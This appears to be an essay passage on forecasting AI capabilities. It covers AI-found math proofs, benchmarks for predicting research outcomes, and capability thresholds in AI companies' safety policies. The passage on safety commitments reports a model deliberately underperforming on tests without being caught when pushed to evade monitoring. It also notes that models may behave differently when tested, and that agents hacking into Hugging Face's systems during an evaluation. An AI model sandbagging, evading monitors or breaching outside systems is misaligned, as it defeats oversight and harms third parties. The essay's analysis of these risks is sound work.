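A forecaster who wanted to know what AI could do should count the question as settled in September 2026, but the official answer will take longer. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), the two-year wait begins only when a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed journal, publishes the solution. Even if a journal had published OpenAI's proof on the day of the announcement, the institute could not award the prize before September 2028.

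Alpöge's proof has further to go because he has not yet written it up as a paper. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), issued on 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expected the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. The institute acknowledged that it had written its rules when computer proof-checking was much less developed, but it still considered a slow evaluation valuable.

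The Navier–Stokes proof also raises a question of credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent almost a year working with Alpöge on closely related problems, using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. This may not matter, because the Clay Institute doesn't accept direct submissions, but the institute's rules allow it to award nothing if it can't decide who deserves the credit.

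To count by the end of 2030, a solution would have to appear in a qualifying outlet by the end of 2028, and the institute would then have to finish its review in time. This is quite possible. But Mayland noted that seven years passed between the publication of the Poincaré proof and the institute's decision, and a similar delay would put the Navier–Stokes decision in 2033. The scores for the 2030 forecasts depend on which standard one applies.

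| Forecast for 2030 | Brier score if yes | Surprisal if yes | Brier score if no | Surprisal if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (the panel) | 0.64 | 2.3 bits | 0.04 | 0.3 bits |
| 40% (Mayland) | 0.36 | 1.3 bits | 0.16 | 0.7 bits |

If the proof is what counts, the answer is yes and Mayland did better. If the Clay Institute has to recognise a solution and doesn't do so by the end of 2030, the panel did better, although the mathematics would be the same. The score for Mayland's 2% forecast for 2027 depends even more on this choice. It was an excellent forecast of official recognition, with an expected Brier score of 0.0004. Someone who mistook it for a forecast of the proof would give it a Brier score of 0.96 and a surprisal of 5.6 bits.

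The two-year rule also makes Mayland's 40% forecast bolder than it looks, because the forecast implies at least a 40% chance of a published solution by the end of 2028. If the median expert took the rule into account too, the panel's 20.4% corresponds to 6% to 7% a year instead of 4.1%. Some experts probably did and others didn't, so the median probably mixes answers to two different questions.

### What people saw coming

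Most forecasters considered a solution by AI possible but not likely by 2030. An event with a 20% chance is not very surprising when it happens, but the early date is more surprising. At 4.1% a year, the chance of a proof within about a year of the survey was around 4%, a surprisal of 4.6 bits. If two separate solutions were independent, the chance of both within 15 months would be a little over 0.1%. But both came from the same rapid improvement in AI's ability to do research mathematics, so they are closer to one large surprise than to two.

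Hassabis came closest. In early 2025 he said that a solution might be a year and a half away, which meant the middle or second half of 2026, and the press had named the right problem. He deserves credit for this, though he said only that it *might* happen by then, and a different company found the solution. He could also see his own company's unpublished work, while Mayland had to decide whether to believe him without seeing it.

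Inside information did not always help with forecasting. OpenAI's researchers had access to the model, and one of them, Noam Brown, said afterwards, "We didn't expect it to solve any." Their agents also tried the Riemann hypothesis that week and did not prove it. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, though someone could reasonably have concluded from the failed attempt that a proof was out of reach for a while.

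Specialists had some warning that Navier–Stokes might be solved. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes hopes of a solution growing in recent years after breakthroughs in the surrounding field. There was much less warning that the Riemann hypothesis would be next. In November 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for its solution was December 2059, which was 33 years too late.

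The few people working on the Navier–Stokes proof could also see part of the route to it. Other mathematicians had already produced singularities in related equations using less smooth forces. In mid-August 2026, Buckmaster and Alpöge did so with smooth forces for two other systems of fluid equations. An expert who knew this could have guessed a similar approach might work for Navier–Stokes. But anyone who knew enough to make that forecast could also have started on the proof, as with Gelfond's method in 1929.

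The rumours that prompted OpenAI's attempt seem to have been wrong. OpenAI later realised that the one it had heard was about Buckmaster and Alpöge, whose published results did not concern a Millennium Prize Problem. A mistaken report that the problem had been solved therefore led OpenAI to solve it, which is an extreme case of what Popper called the Oedipus effect. Willison suggests that rumours of unpublished proofs may now set off expensive AI searches for them. If so, the date of a discovery will depend partly on rumours, which benchmark trends cannot predict.

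None of these forecasters described the arguments. They could state the Riemann hypothesis because Bernhard Riemann had stated it in 1859 and thousands of later papers had assumed it, but they had no comparable description of the chain of theta lifts. The proof's form was also unexpected. Maier reports that its 250,000 pages surprised the mathematician Thomas Bloom more than the claim that the hypothesis had been proved.

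### When the expected answer is wrong

Some discoveries of the same autumn were harder to forecast because experts expected the wrong answer. The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound, into its frequencies. The fast method that James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965 takes about n log n operations for n samples. *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) explains how computers can use it to multiply very large numbers. They transform the digits of both numbers, multiply the results point by point, transform back and carry. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes at least about n log n steps. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found an algorithm that reached this bound in 2019, and most specialists thought all that remained was to prove that no algorithm could do better.

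On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published algorithms, found by an unreleased model, that multiply and compute Fourier transforms in slightly fewer than n log n steps. The multiplication result contradicted the usual belief more directly. Maier (2026) notes in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that whether the Fourier transform needed the factor of log n had long been an open question. On 24 November OpenAI answered that question for the standard theoretical model, where the minimum number of steps is about n times the square root of log n.

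Popper's argument did not rule out forecasting the multiplication result, since "an algorithm faster than n log n" describes it. The obstacle was that the probability of finding such an algorithm by 2030 is the probability that one exists, multiplied by the probability that someone finds it in time if it does. If an expert in 2025 had put the first at 5% and the second, with a generous allowance for progress in AI, at 40%, the forecast would have been 2%, with a surprisal of 5.6 bits. Better knowledge of AI could not have raised the forecast above 5%. This was less of a problem for the Riemann hypothesis because most mathematicians already believed it.

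The practical effects were much easier to foresee. Fixed overhead reduces the speedup from the new methods. Without counting it, the best possible speedup for about a million samples looks substantial, because log n is 20 and its square root is about 4.5. Vitalik calls the multiplication algorithm "galactic", meaning that its overhead is so large that it would never help with numbers of any practical size. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, likewise calls the October transform faster only in a very theoretical sense. An engineer who had predicted that phones would still use the old method in 2027 would have had no reason to revise that forecast.

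Experts also sometimes overestimate what is possible. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that two n-by-n tables of numbers could be multiplied in roughly n² steps. OpenAI proved in November that the true exponent is 9/4, so the algorithms they expected do not exist. These examples are also the most memorable from a large batch. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a count of 377 results in OpenAI's October release, most of them from a single prompt. A forecaster can't derive a base rate for expert error from these examples without knowing how many of the 377 contradicted what specialists believed.

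## Predicting the content of research before it is done

Nobody who gave odds on the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs said how the proofs would work. Since 2025, researchers have tested forecasts of what research will find, mostly forecasts by language models. A model can answer thousands of questions quickly, and because its training data stop at a known date, researchers can test it on later papers. In some tests the forecaster reads descriptions of two ideas and predicts which works better, while in others it has to propose an idea that nobody has published. In general, forecasts are worse or harder to grade when the question gives less information about the answer.

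### Which of two ideas works better

Researchers choosing between two methods would like to know which one works before spending months on either. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether this can be predicted. They took pairs of methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a language model into ignoring its safety training, and described each without its results. The forecaster had to say which method would win on more of the paper's benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one method published after 1 June 2024, the training data cutoff of their main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

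Without special training, GPT-4.1 was right 52% of the time, and other leading models of the time did about as well, even when they could look up older papers. After extra training on 6,000 earlier pairs, GPT-4.1 reached 77%. Each model saw every pair twice, in both orders, and changing its answer counted as an error. A model that guessed afresh each time would therefore have scored 25%, not 50%, which makes 52% somewhat better than it looks.

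Twenty-five researchers in language processing, in groups of five, judged 45 of the pairs on topics they knew. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (49%), while the specially trained model was right on 29 (64%). Counting only the answers of the researcher who scored best on each topic would have raised the human total to just 27. With so few pairs, the model's true accuracy on questions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%. The researchers spent only about nine minutes on each pair, far less than most people would spend thinking about a project of their own. Still, their score is a good reason to distrust quick expert opinions about which idea will work.

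The best protection against memorised answers was a set of 35 ideas that had never appeared online. AI produced about half of them and human experts the rest, and researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. Wen and colleagues compared each idea with an existing method and dropped the ties, which left 33 pairs. The model picked the better one in 21 pairs, or 64%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, and always choosing the existing method might also have done well if most of the new ideas failed. The result is encouraging, but these two possibilities make it weak evidence.

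The model does not seem to rely mainly on superficial clues. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference. Wen and colleagues also tested 289 possible biases, such as a preference for ideas with more complicated mathematics. On average, accuracy was 81% when a bias would have favoured the right answer and 69% when it would have favoured the wrong one.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models can learn the same skill with special training. They matched or beat GPT-5 on comparisons from outside language processing, although one model's training data ended nine months before GPT-5's.

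### What an experiment will find

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models and human experts could predict the results of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, taken from papers published after March 2025. Forecasters received a description of the setup and the measurements. The AI models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and the human experts about 20%.

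But the experts could tell which of their predictions were likely to be right. Both they and the models rated how predictable each result was without doing the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% for the results they rated least predictable to 80% for those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. A laboratory could use the experts' forecasts to skip some experiments, but it could do little with the models' forecasts because their ratings don't show which ones are likely to be right.

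### Five answers about one painkiller

In the test by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 chose pathways well but predicted whether an advance would happen no better than chance. The painkiller study mentioned earlier shows what the questions involve.

Morphine and fentanyl relieve pain by activating the mu opioid receptor, a protein on nerve cells, but they can slow breathing dangerously. An active receptor makes a partner protein swap one small molecule, GDP, for another, GTP. The swap can also run backwards. In December 2025, researchers reported two compounds that promote the release of GTP more than its binding. In mice, low doses of such a compound made the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl stronger and longer without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart.

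| Question | GPT-5.4's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will someone report this by December 2025? | No | Yes |
| Will someone report a preference for GTP release that does not improve pain relief? | Yes | No |
| Which of four approaches is most likely to work? | Compounds that activate the receptor less fully | Compounds that favour GTP release |
| When will it happen? | November 2029 | December 2025 |
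| How could someone do it? | Model the receptor's behaviour over time and use the model to design compounds | Compounds that favour GTP release |

GPT-5.4's choice of approach was sensible. It rejected two of the options because the evidence up to 2025 was against them, and many pharmacologists might have done the same. Its own long, technical proposal described a way of searching for a drug but included no prediction of what the search would find.

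This was typical. Across all the events, GPT-5.4's proposals scored 6.2 out of 10 for technical detail but only 3.3 for matching the approach researchers took. On the grading scale, 3 to 4 means roughly the right area without the key specifics. The scores are approximate because another AI model did the grading, and on a sample of 60 answers its overall scores had a correlation of only 0.34 with those of human graders. A proposal could also score low for matching even if its method was better than the one researchers used.

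The near-chance score on whether advances would happen is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues created questions with the answer "no" by altering true claims, for example by raising a measured 70 decibels to 75. For a sample of 500 events, they let GPT-5.4 search the web with no date limit, so it could look up what had happened. It then got 96% of the pathway questions right but only 60% of the yes-or-no questions. In one case it found the right paper but ignored an added condition that the particles be smaller than 2 nanometres. Some of its errors therefore came from careless reading rather than a lack of foresight.

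People did better on these questions. Given the same background material on 100 AI advances, they answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions and 67% of the pathway questions correctly, while the older GPT-4o scored 53% and 40%. However, many of the events had already happened when the participants answered. Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognised, but some may have remembered more than they realised.

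### Guessing a paper from its sources

*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) had models write their predictions instead of choosing from options. For each of about 53,000 AI papers, a model read the titles and abstracts of the few earlier papers that had most influenced the new paper, then had to write the new paper's title and abstract. Another model scored the prediction from 1 to 10 for its similarity to the real title and abstract.

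A reworded version of the real abstract scored 10, and a random paper from the same broad field scored 1.3. GPT-5 scored 5.6, not far above the 4.3 for copying one of the sources unchanged.

Some guesses were very close. A paper from September 2025 showed how to use a particular direction in the space of a language model's internal states to detect that a question has no answer in the text provided. GPT-4o proposed a general system for handling flawed questions and scored 4. A version of GPT-5 that could also search older papers proposed "Answerability Directions", which used nearly the same method as the paper, and scored 9.

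But most of the ideas were already in the sources. One described a similar geometric pattern for true and false statements, and several others dealt with unanswerable questions. Combining them was the remaining step, and it can be a real discovery, but choosing those papers out of hundreds of thousands is a large part of the work. When Ajith and colleagues asked systems to predict a paper's main sources from its authors and the earlier literature, only about one in 15 of the top guesses was right.

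They also linked several models to simulate a year of AI research. The simulated papers were less varied than real ones, and over the year they increasingly resembled earlier simulated papers. A forecaster like this may predict typical papers well, but most of the surprise comes from unusual ones.

### Forecasting whatever comes next

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces IdeaForecastBench, a test with no target paper. It covers 52 machine learning topics and 12 starting dates. For each topic and date, a model is given earlier papers on the topic and predicts five ideas that researchers will pursue. For each idea, a computer finds the ten most similar papers from the four months after the starting date, and an AI judge decides whether any of them matches.

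The judge gives each paper 0 to 3 points for addressing the same problem, 0 to 3 for using the same method, and 0 to 3 for how closely it carries out the specific idea. A paper counts as a match if it gets at least 5 points for problem and method together and at least 2 for the specific idea.

For example, one forecast from October 2024 described an automated search for ways to break a language model's safety rules over a long conversation, by planning tactics and refining the wording at each turn. The judge accepted a paper about an AI attacker that chose among seven known tactics, with scores of 3, 2 and 2. It rejected a paper on AutoDAN-Turbo, with scores of 3, 2 and 1, because that system discovered its own tactics. The rejection is reasonable, since this was the new part of AutoDAN-Turbo and wasn't in the forecast. But the forecast's one-line summary doesn't specify where the tactics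 would come from, so another judge could have accepted both papers. In an earlier version of the test, Li and colleagues had eight people judge matches, and their judgments agreed only slightly more often than chance.

The best results came when a model condensed recent papers into a paragraph and then forecast from it. The table shows how often at least one of the five ideas matched, and what share of all the ideas matched.

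| Model | At least one match | Ideas that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53% | 17% |

The two Qwen2.5 models are small and fairly old, so they probably did not really foresee research better than GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues had another model rate how broad the forecasts were, without seeing which had matched. On a scale from 0 (very narrow) to 12, GPT-4.1's forecasts averaged 3.6 and the Qwen2.5 models' about 6.5. The broadest forecasts matched about twice as often as the narrowest. An average of 313 new papers appeared on each topic in the four months, which gave a broad idea many chances to match.

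Under a stricter rule that required full marks for the specific idea, Qwen2.5-7B's lead over GPT-4.1 fell only from 19 to 16 percentage points. But a broad idea can still earn full marks, because a paper can carry it out completely. Nobody knows how much of the lead comes from foresight. A model could therefore reach a 95% hit rate with very little foresight, especially since continuing an existing line of work also counts as a match.

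### Questions that give away the answer

In the painkiller example, the yes-or-no question mentions compounds that favour GTP release, which is the correct answer to the question about approaches. Wu and colleagues had to describe the discovery to ask whether it would happen, and the description contained the main idea. MacIntyre's wheel has the same problem, since nobody can ask whether someone will invent the wheel without saying what a wheel is.

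A vaguer question, such as "Will there be a safer way to use opioids?", reveals less about the discovery, but people can then disagree about whether a particular result counts. Li and colleagues revealed almost nothing about later papers, which made the predictions hard to judge. Each test handles this trade-off differently.

| Test | What the forecaster is told | What is left to predict |
|---|---|---|
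| Wen and colleagues | Two complete ideas | Which one scores higher |
| Sehwag and colleagues | The design of an experiment | Its result |
| Wu and colleagues, pathways | The problem and four approaches | Which approach works |
| Wu and colleagues, proposals | The problem | An approach |
| Ajith and colleagues | A paper's main sources | Its idea |
| Li and colleagues | Earlier papers on a topic | Any idea that someone will pursue |

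Within a single test, questions are usually harder without answer options. Models in *SciPredict* generally did best on multiple-choice questions, worse when they had to describe the result, and worst when they had to give a number.

*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measures how much a question reveals by having a model play a version of Twenty Questions about a recent paper. The model asks a multiple-choice question and gives each possible answer a probability. A second model, which has seen a summary of the paper, picks the best answer, and the surprisal of that answer, in bits, counts against the first model. The game ends when the first model states the paper's central idea well enough to satisfy a judge.

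In their simplified illustration, the target is a well-known design for image-recognition networks. The model first asks which field the idea belongs to and gives computer vision a probability of 30%, so that answer provides 1.74 bits of information. After three answers, which provide 7.38 bits in total, it states the idea. If it had instead picked answers at random according to its own probabilities, it would have picked the same three with a probability of 2^(−7.38), or about 0.6%. The total number of bits therefore gives a minimum for the chance that the model would produce the idea without help.

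On 87 popular AI papers from May to September 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 needed a median of 69.9 bits of help to reach a paper's idea. This implies that its chance of producing a typical one of these ideas unaided is at least about 1 in 10^21. The true chance could be much higher, since many other series of questions might lead to the same idea and better questions would reduce the number of bits needed. The result therefore doesn't show that the model could never have thought of the idea.

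Choosing the right idea from a list is a forecast of content, but a very small one. Picking correctly from four equally likely options supplies 2 bits of information. If the idea takes about 70 bits to specify, the person who wrote the options supplied the other 68. The choice can still be valuable to a funder who has four proposals and money for one, provided that one of the four is right.

### Would better models close the gap?

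The poor results may be temporary, because most of these experiments used models that newer ones have overtaken. The scores of OpenAI's models over about two years give this possibility some support.

| Task | GPT-4o | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right pathway from four | 53% | 79% (GPT-5.4) |
| Saying whether an advance will happen | 52% | 49% (GPT-5.4) |
| Technical detail of proposals, out of 10 | 2.9 | 6.2 (GPT-5.4) |
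| Match with the approach actually taken, out of 10 | 2.2 | 3.3 (GPT-5.4) |
| Recreating a paper from its sources, 1 to 10 | 4.7 | 5.6 (GPT-5.2) |

Models have become much better at recognising the right approach and at writing detailed proposals, but have improved less at producing the approach that researchers go on to use. GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-5 at recreating papers. But these results don't include the strongest models of late 2026. In *Priced Guidance*, which tested some of them, the open-source GLM 5.3 needed a median of 102.4 bits of guidance, 32.5 more than Fable 5.1. Each bit saved doubles the guaranteed minimum chance of producing the idea unaided, so the minimum for Fable 5.1 is about six billion times higher. Using three leading models together lowered the median to 55.8 bits. Progress may therefore be faster than the table suggests, although from a very low starting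 point.

Newer models also have newer training data, which may include the answers. If memory explained the results of Wu and colleagues, scores should be much lower for events that happened after a model's training data end. On the pathway questions, GPT-5.4's accuracy was only 4 percentage points lower for those events, and its overall score for proposals was the same. Ajith and colleagues likewise found that overlap between the training data and the test period made little difference. Memory therefore probably explains only a small part of these scores, though a model may have learned clues from related papers without remembering the one in question.

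*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar check, with questions about conference awards from both before and after a cutoff date. The models also worked offline. Most of the questions are about how a paper will be received, such as which of four papers will get the most citations, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can predict a discovery.

According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), asking a current model to behave as if its knowledge stopped earlier does not reliably remove the later knowledge. An alternative is Talkie, a model trained only on English text from before 1930. Its developers avoided modern AI tools for reading scanned pages, because these can insert present-day facts into old documents. Someone could ask Talkie to predict decades of later discoveries, including the 1934 solution of Hilbert's seventh problem. But Talkie is small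 by current standards, so if it failed, this would be weak evidence of what a stronger model could have predicted.

The cleanest test is to record forecasts before anyone knows the answers. Wu and colleagues have begun doing this with questions such as which work would win the 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics. Such tests take years to produce many results, and by then the models that made the forecasts will be out of date.

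Better models could also close the gap by making the discoveries themselves, as OpenAI's model did for Navier–Stokes. The painkiller is different because a model could have proposed compounds that favour GTP release, but somebody still had to test them in mice.

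## Safety commitments tied to named capabilities

A company that cannot predict what its next AI model will be able to do can still decide in advance how to respond if the model has a particular dangerous ability. An *if-then commitment* is a promise to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a *capability threshold*. Karnofsky (2024) argues for this approach, which he helped develop, in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. He is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the first companies to adopt the approach, and discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models.

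### From a threat to a safeguard

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. This threshold shows how the parts of a commitment fit together.

Such a commitment starts with a *threat model*, an account of how the harm would come about. Karnofsky explains that someone with the right expertise could make certain weapons on a modest budget. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them want to use it that way. If a model could advise beginners as well as a human expert can, many more people would be able to make such a weapon.

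The capability threshold describes the ability that would make this possible. Anthropic's threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. People could disagree about what "significantly" means. In Karnofsky's more precise example, the model would have to give a user with $50,000, six months and no deep expertise a better than 10% chance of success.

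Somebody then has to test whether the model has the ability. The most direct way to do this would be to give the model to one group of people, give another group only search engines and textbooks, and count how many in each group succeeded in making and releasing a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions about biology. Answering questions is easier than guiding a beginner through the real work, so a model that answers badly probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that answers well may still lack it.

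The trigger is the test result that puts the safety commitment into effect. A model may improve after a test, and testers may fail to get its best performance, so a company can leave a buffer by acting when the model seems close to the capability threshold.

The last part is the safeguard. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (*ASL-3*) protections. These include programs that block dangerous requests and answers, controls on which users are exempt from the blocking, and continual testing for ways around the protections. They also include security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has the weights can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. In Karnofsky's example, a developer that cannot provide the safeguards must not release or even store the model, which probably means pausing development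 as the model nears the threshold.

### A condition instead of a date

An if-then commitment doesn't depend on when the named capability will arrive, so someone who expects it next year and someone who doubts it will ever arrive can support the same commitment. The first expects the commitment to produce safeguards soon, and the second expects it to require little more than some testing. This is an advantage because most forecasters have been badly wrong about the timing of AI progress. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, write that such commitments "partially escape" reliance on prediction, because they specify who will act and how, but not when.

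A company can also commit more easily before it has a dangerous model, because it gives up nothing by promising to hold one back. Once it has spent billions of dollars on the model and its competitors are close behind, it has strong reasons to decide that the danger is small. An Anthropic board member quoted by Semafor compared the company's original policy to being tied to the mast, as Odysseus was so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

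But a company that wants to avoid a pause still has to forecast dates. Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to build, and tests give four months' warning before a model reaches the threshold. The company must either start building eight months before the warning, based on a forecast, or pause for eight months after the model reaches the threshold. Karnofsky recommends that companies predict when their models will reach a threshold and plan staffing accordingly.

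The approach also relies on forecasts that don't involve dates. It assumes that the company has chosen the right abilities to watch, that its tests will detect them, and that its safeguards will work.

### Abilities that are not on the list

OpenAI has published its rules for choosing. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an ability most closely if it meets five criteria:

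- There is a plausible way for it to cause severe harm.
- Tests can measure it.
- The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- People could not already do the same harm with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Three areas met the criteria in April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Persuasion had been on the previous list, but OpenAI announced that it would now handle that risk outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. As a result, no score on a persuasion test can trigger a safeguard under the framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as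 a critical risk.

Persuasion is a poor fit for an if-then commitment. Its harm would probably come from many small effects, and it is hard to say what test score would mean that a model could change an election. Karnofsky concedes that companies may do better to respond to gradual risks as they notice them. OpenAI's decision may therefore have been reasonable, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, because two of the five criteria concern how measurable and how sudden a harm is, and a severe harm can be neither measurable nor sudden.

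Anthropic's July 2026 policy has a more surprising gap, as none of its four thresholds concerns hacking. They cover known weapons, new weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI and automated research, and the company's changelog mentions no hacking threshold added or dropped since the policy was rewritten in February. Yet in April Anthropic had withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of a leap in hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Anthropic seems to have made one of its most important safety decisions of the year without a threshold that required it.

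*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. A company that had scheduled its safeguards by the trend would have been about seven months late. The wording of a threshold would also have mattered, because the model could clearly pass one for exploiting flaws while it remained unclear whether it passed one for finding them.

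Companies have also set thresholds for abilities that later seemed less dangerous. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024 the company decided that the level of ability it had described did not justify those safeguards. If a model reached that level, the company would now only run further tests and speed up its preparations.

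Popper's argument explains why no list can include an ability that nobody has conceived of. But persuasion and hacking were both familiar, and OpenAI had been tracking hacking since 2023. Better forecasts would not necessarily have put both on every list, because companies also have to decide which foreseeable dangers can be managed with a threshold.

### When tests cannot settle the question

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards without knowing whether its models had reached the threshold for weapons. Anthropic (2026) later described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick tests. The company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and those results were ambiguous too. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials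 finish.

Other companies faced the same problem. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. In practice, the condition for adding safeguards had changed from a model having the ability to the company being unable to show that it didn't.

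This can be a sensible response to what Bengio and colleagues call the *evidence dilemma*. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. How much evidence they need depends on what the measure costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous ability would cause $100 billion of damage and that either a filter or a pause would prevent all of it. A $100 million filter is worth having if the chance that the model has the ability is above 0.1%. A $20 billion pause is worth it only if that chance is above 20%. An ambiguous test result can therefore justify a filter without justifying a pause. This helps explain why Anthropic could add its own safeguards but found that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action by the whole industry.

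Some thresholds are ambiguous even when the measurements are good. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if improvements in computing power and efficiency together used to multiply effective compute by 9 each year, they would now have to multiply it by 81. METR's estimate of the recent speedup at Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times, includes values below and above the required doubling, and AI may already have contributed to the earlier rate. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026 and acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

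It is also hard to know how large a buffer to leave. Anthropic's first policy required tests designed to give warning before a sixfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods. In its review of the first year, Anthropic admitted that tests in one area had not been designed to do this, and that it could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques. It also extended the usual interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left too little time to improve the tests. The longer interval allows more time for that work, but it also lets capabilities grow further between rounds. At METR's doubling time of 130.8 days, time horizons grow by a factor of about 1.6 in three months and 2.6 in six.

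Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that when researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. The monitors therefore would not reliably reveal whether Astra was hiding its abilities in ordinary tests. The result doesn't show that it does so, because Astra was responding to instructions.

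One way to avoid these problems is to choose a threshold that is easy to measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed shared safety standards. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes one of its principles, that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond "successive capability thresholds". According to Downes, OpenAI refers to *perplexity* as a standard for measuring progress. Perplexity is another way of expressing a model's loss. It is easy to measure but a poor guide to particular skills, so a perplexity threshold would be difficult to connect with a specific danger. Downes considers the whole proposal a fancy way of setting no limits.

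### Having the safeguard ready

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds in each area. A model at the *High* level needs safeguards before release, and one at the *Critical* level also needs them during development. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

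*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the document, points out as a weakness that OpenAI had not worked out the Critical safeguards when it published this version in April 2025. The framework instead required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified them. This is reasonable because engineers may not be able to design protection against an ability they have not yet seen, but it leaves a promise to stop in place of a finished safeguard.

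Sixteen months later, the company had to decide what to do about that promise. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused any work on the model that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the threshold. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack. OpenAI also judged its new safeguards sufficient and released the model on 3 September.

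The commitment worked in some respects. OpenAI had named the right ability in advance and described it specifically enough for experts to recognise. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It held back some larger training runs, one of which restarted on 28 August, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether this satisfied the requirement to halt depends on when OpenAI had specified the Critical safeguards, which is difficult for an outsider to judge.

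The effectiveness of the safeguards is also uncertain. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who could make ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would get past the refusals at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore adds other protections, such as programs that block dangerous requests, monitoring of accounts and limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities. Multiplying the failure rates of these layers gives the overall risk only if the layers fail independently, and a clever attack might defeat several at once.

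In one of that summer's incidents, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of another unreleased model when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its security. Developers have to let an AI agent try to hack to find out whether it can, so the test itself can be dangerous, although they usually think of testing as something that happens before the danger.

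### Do the commitments bind?

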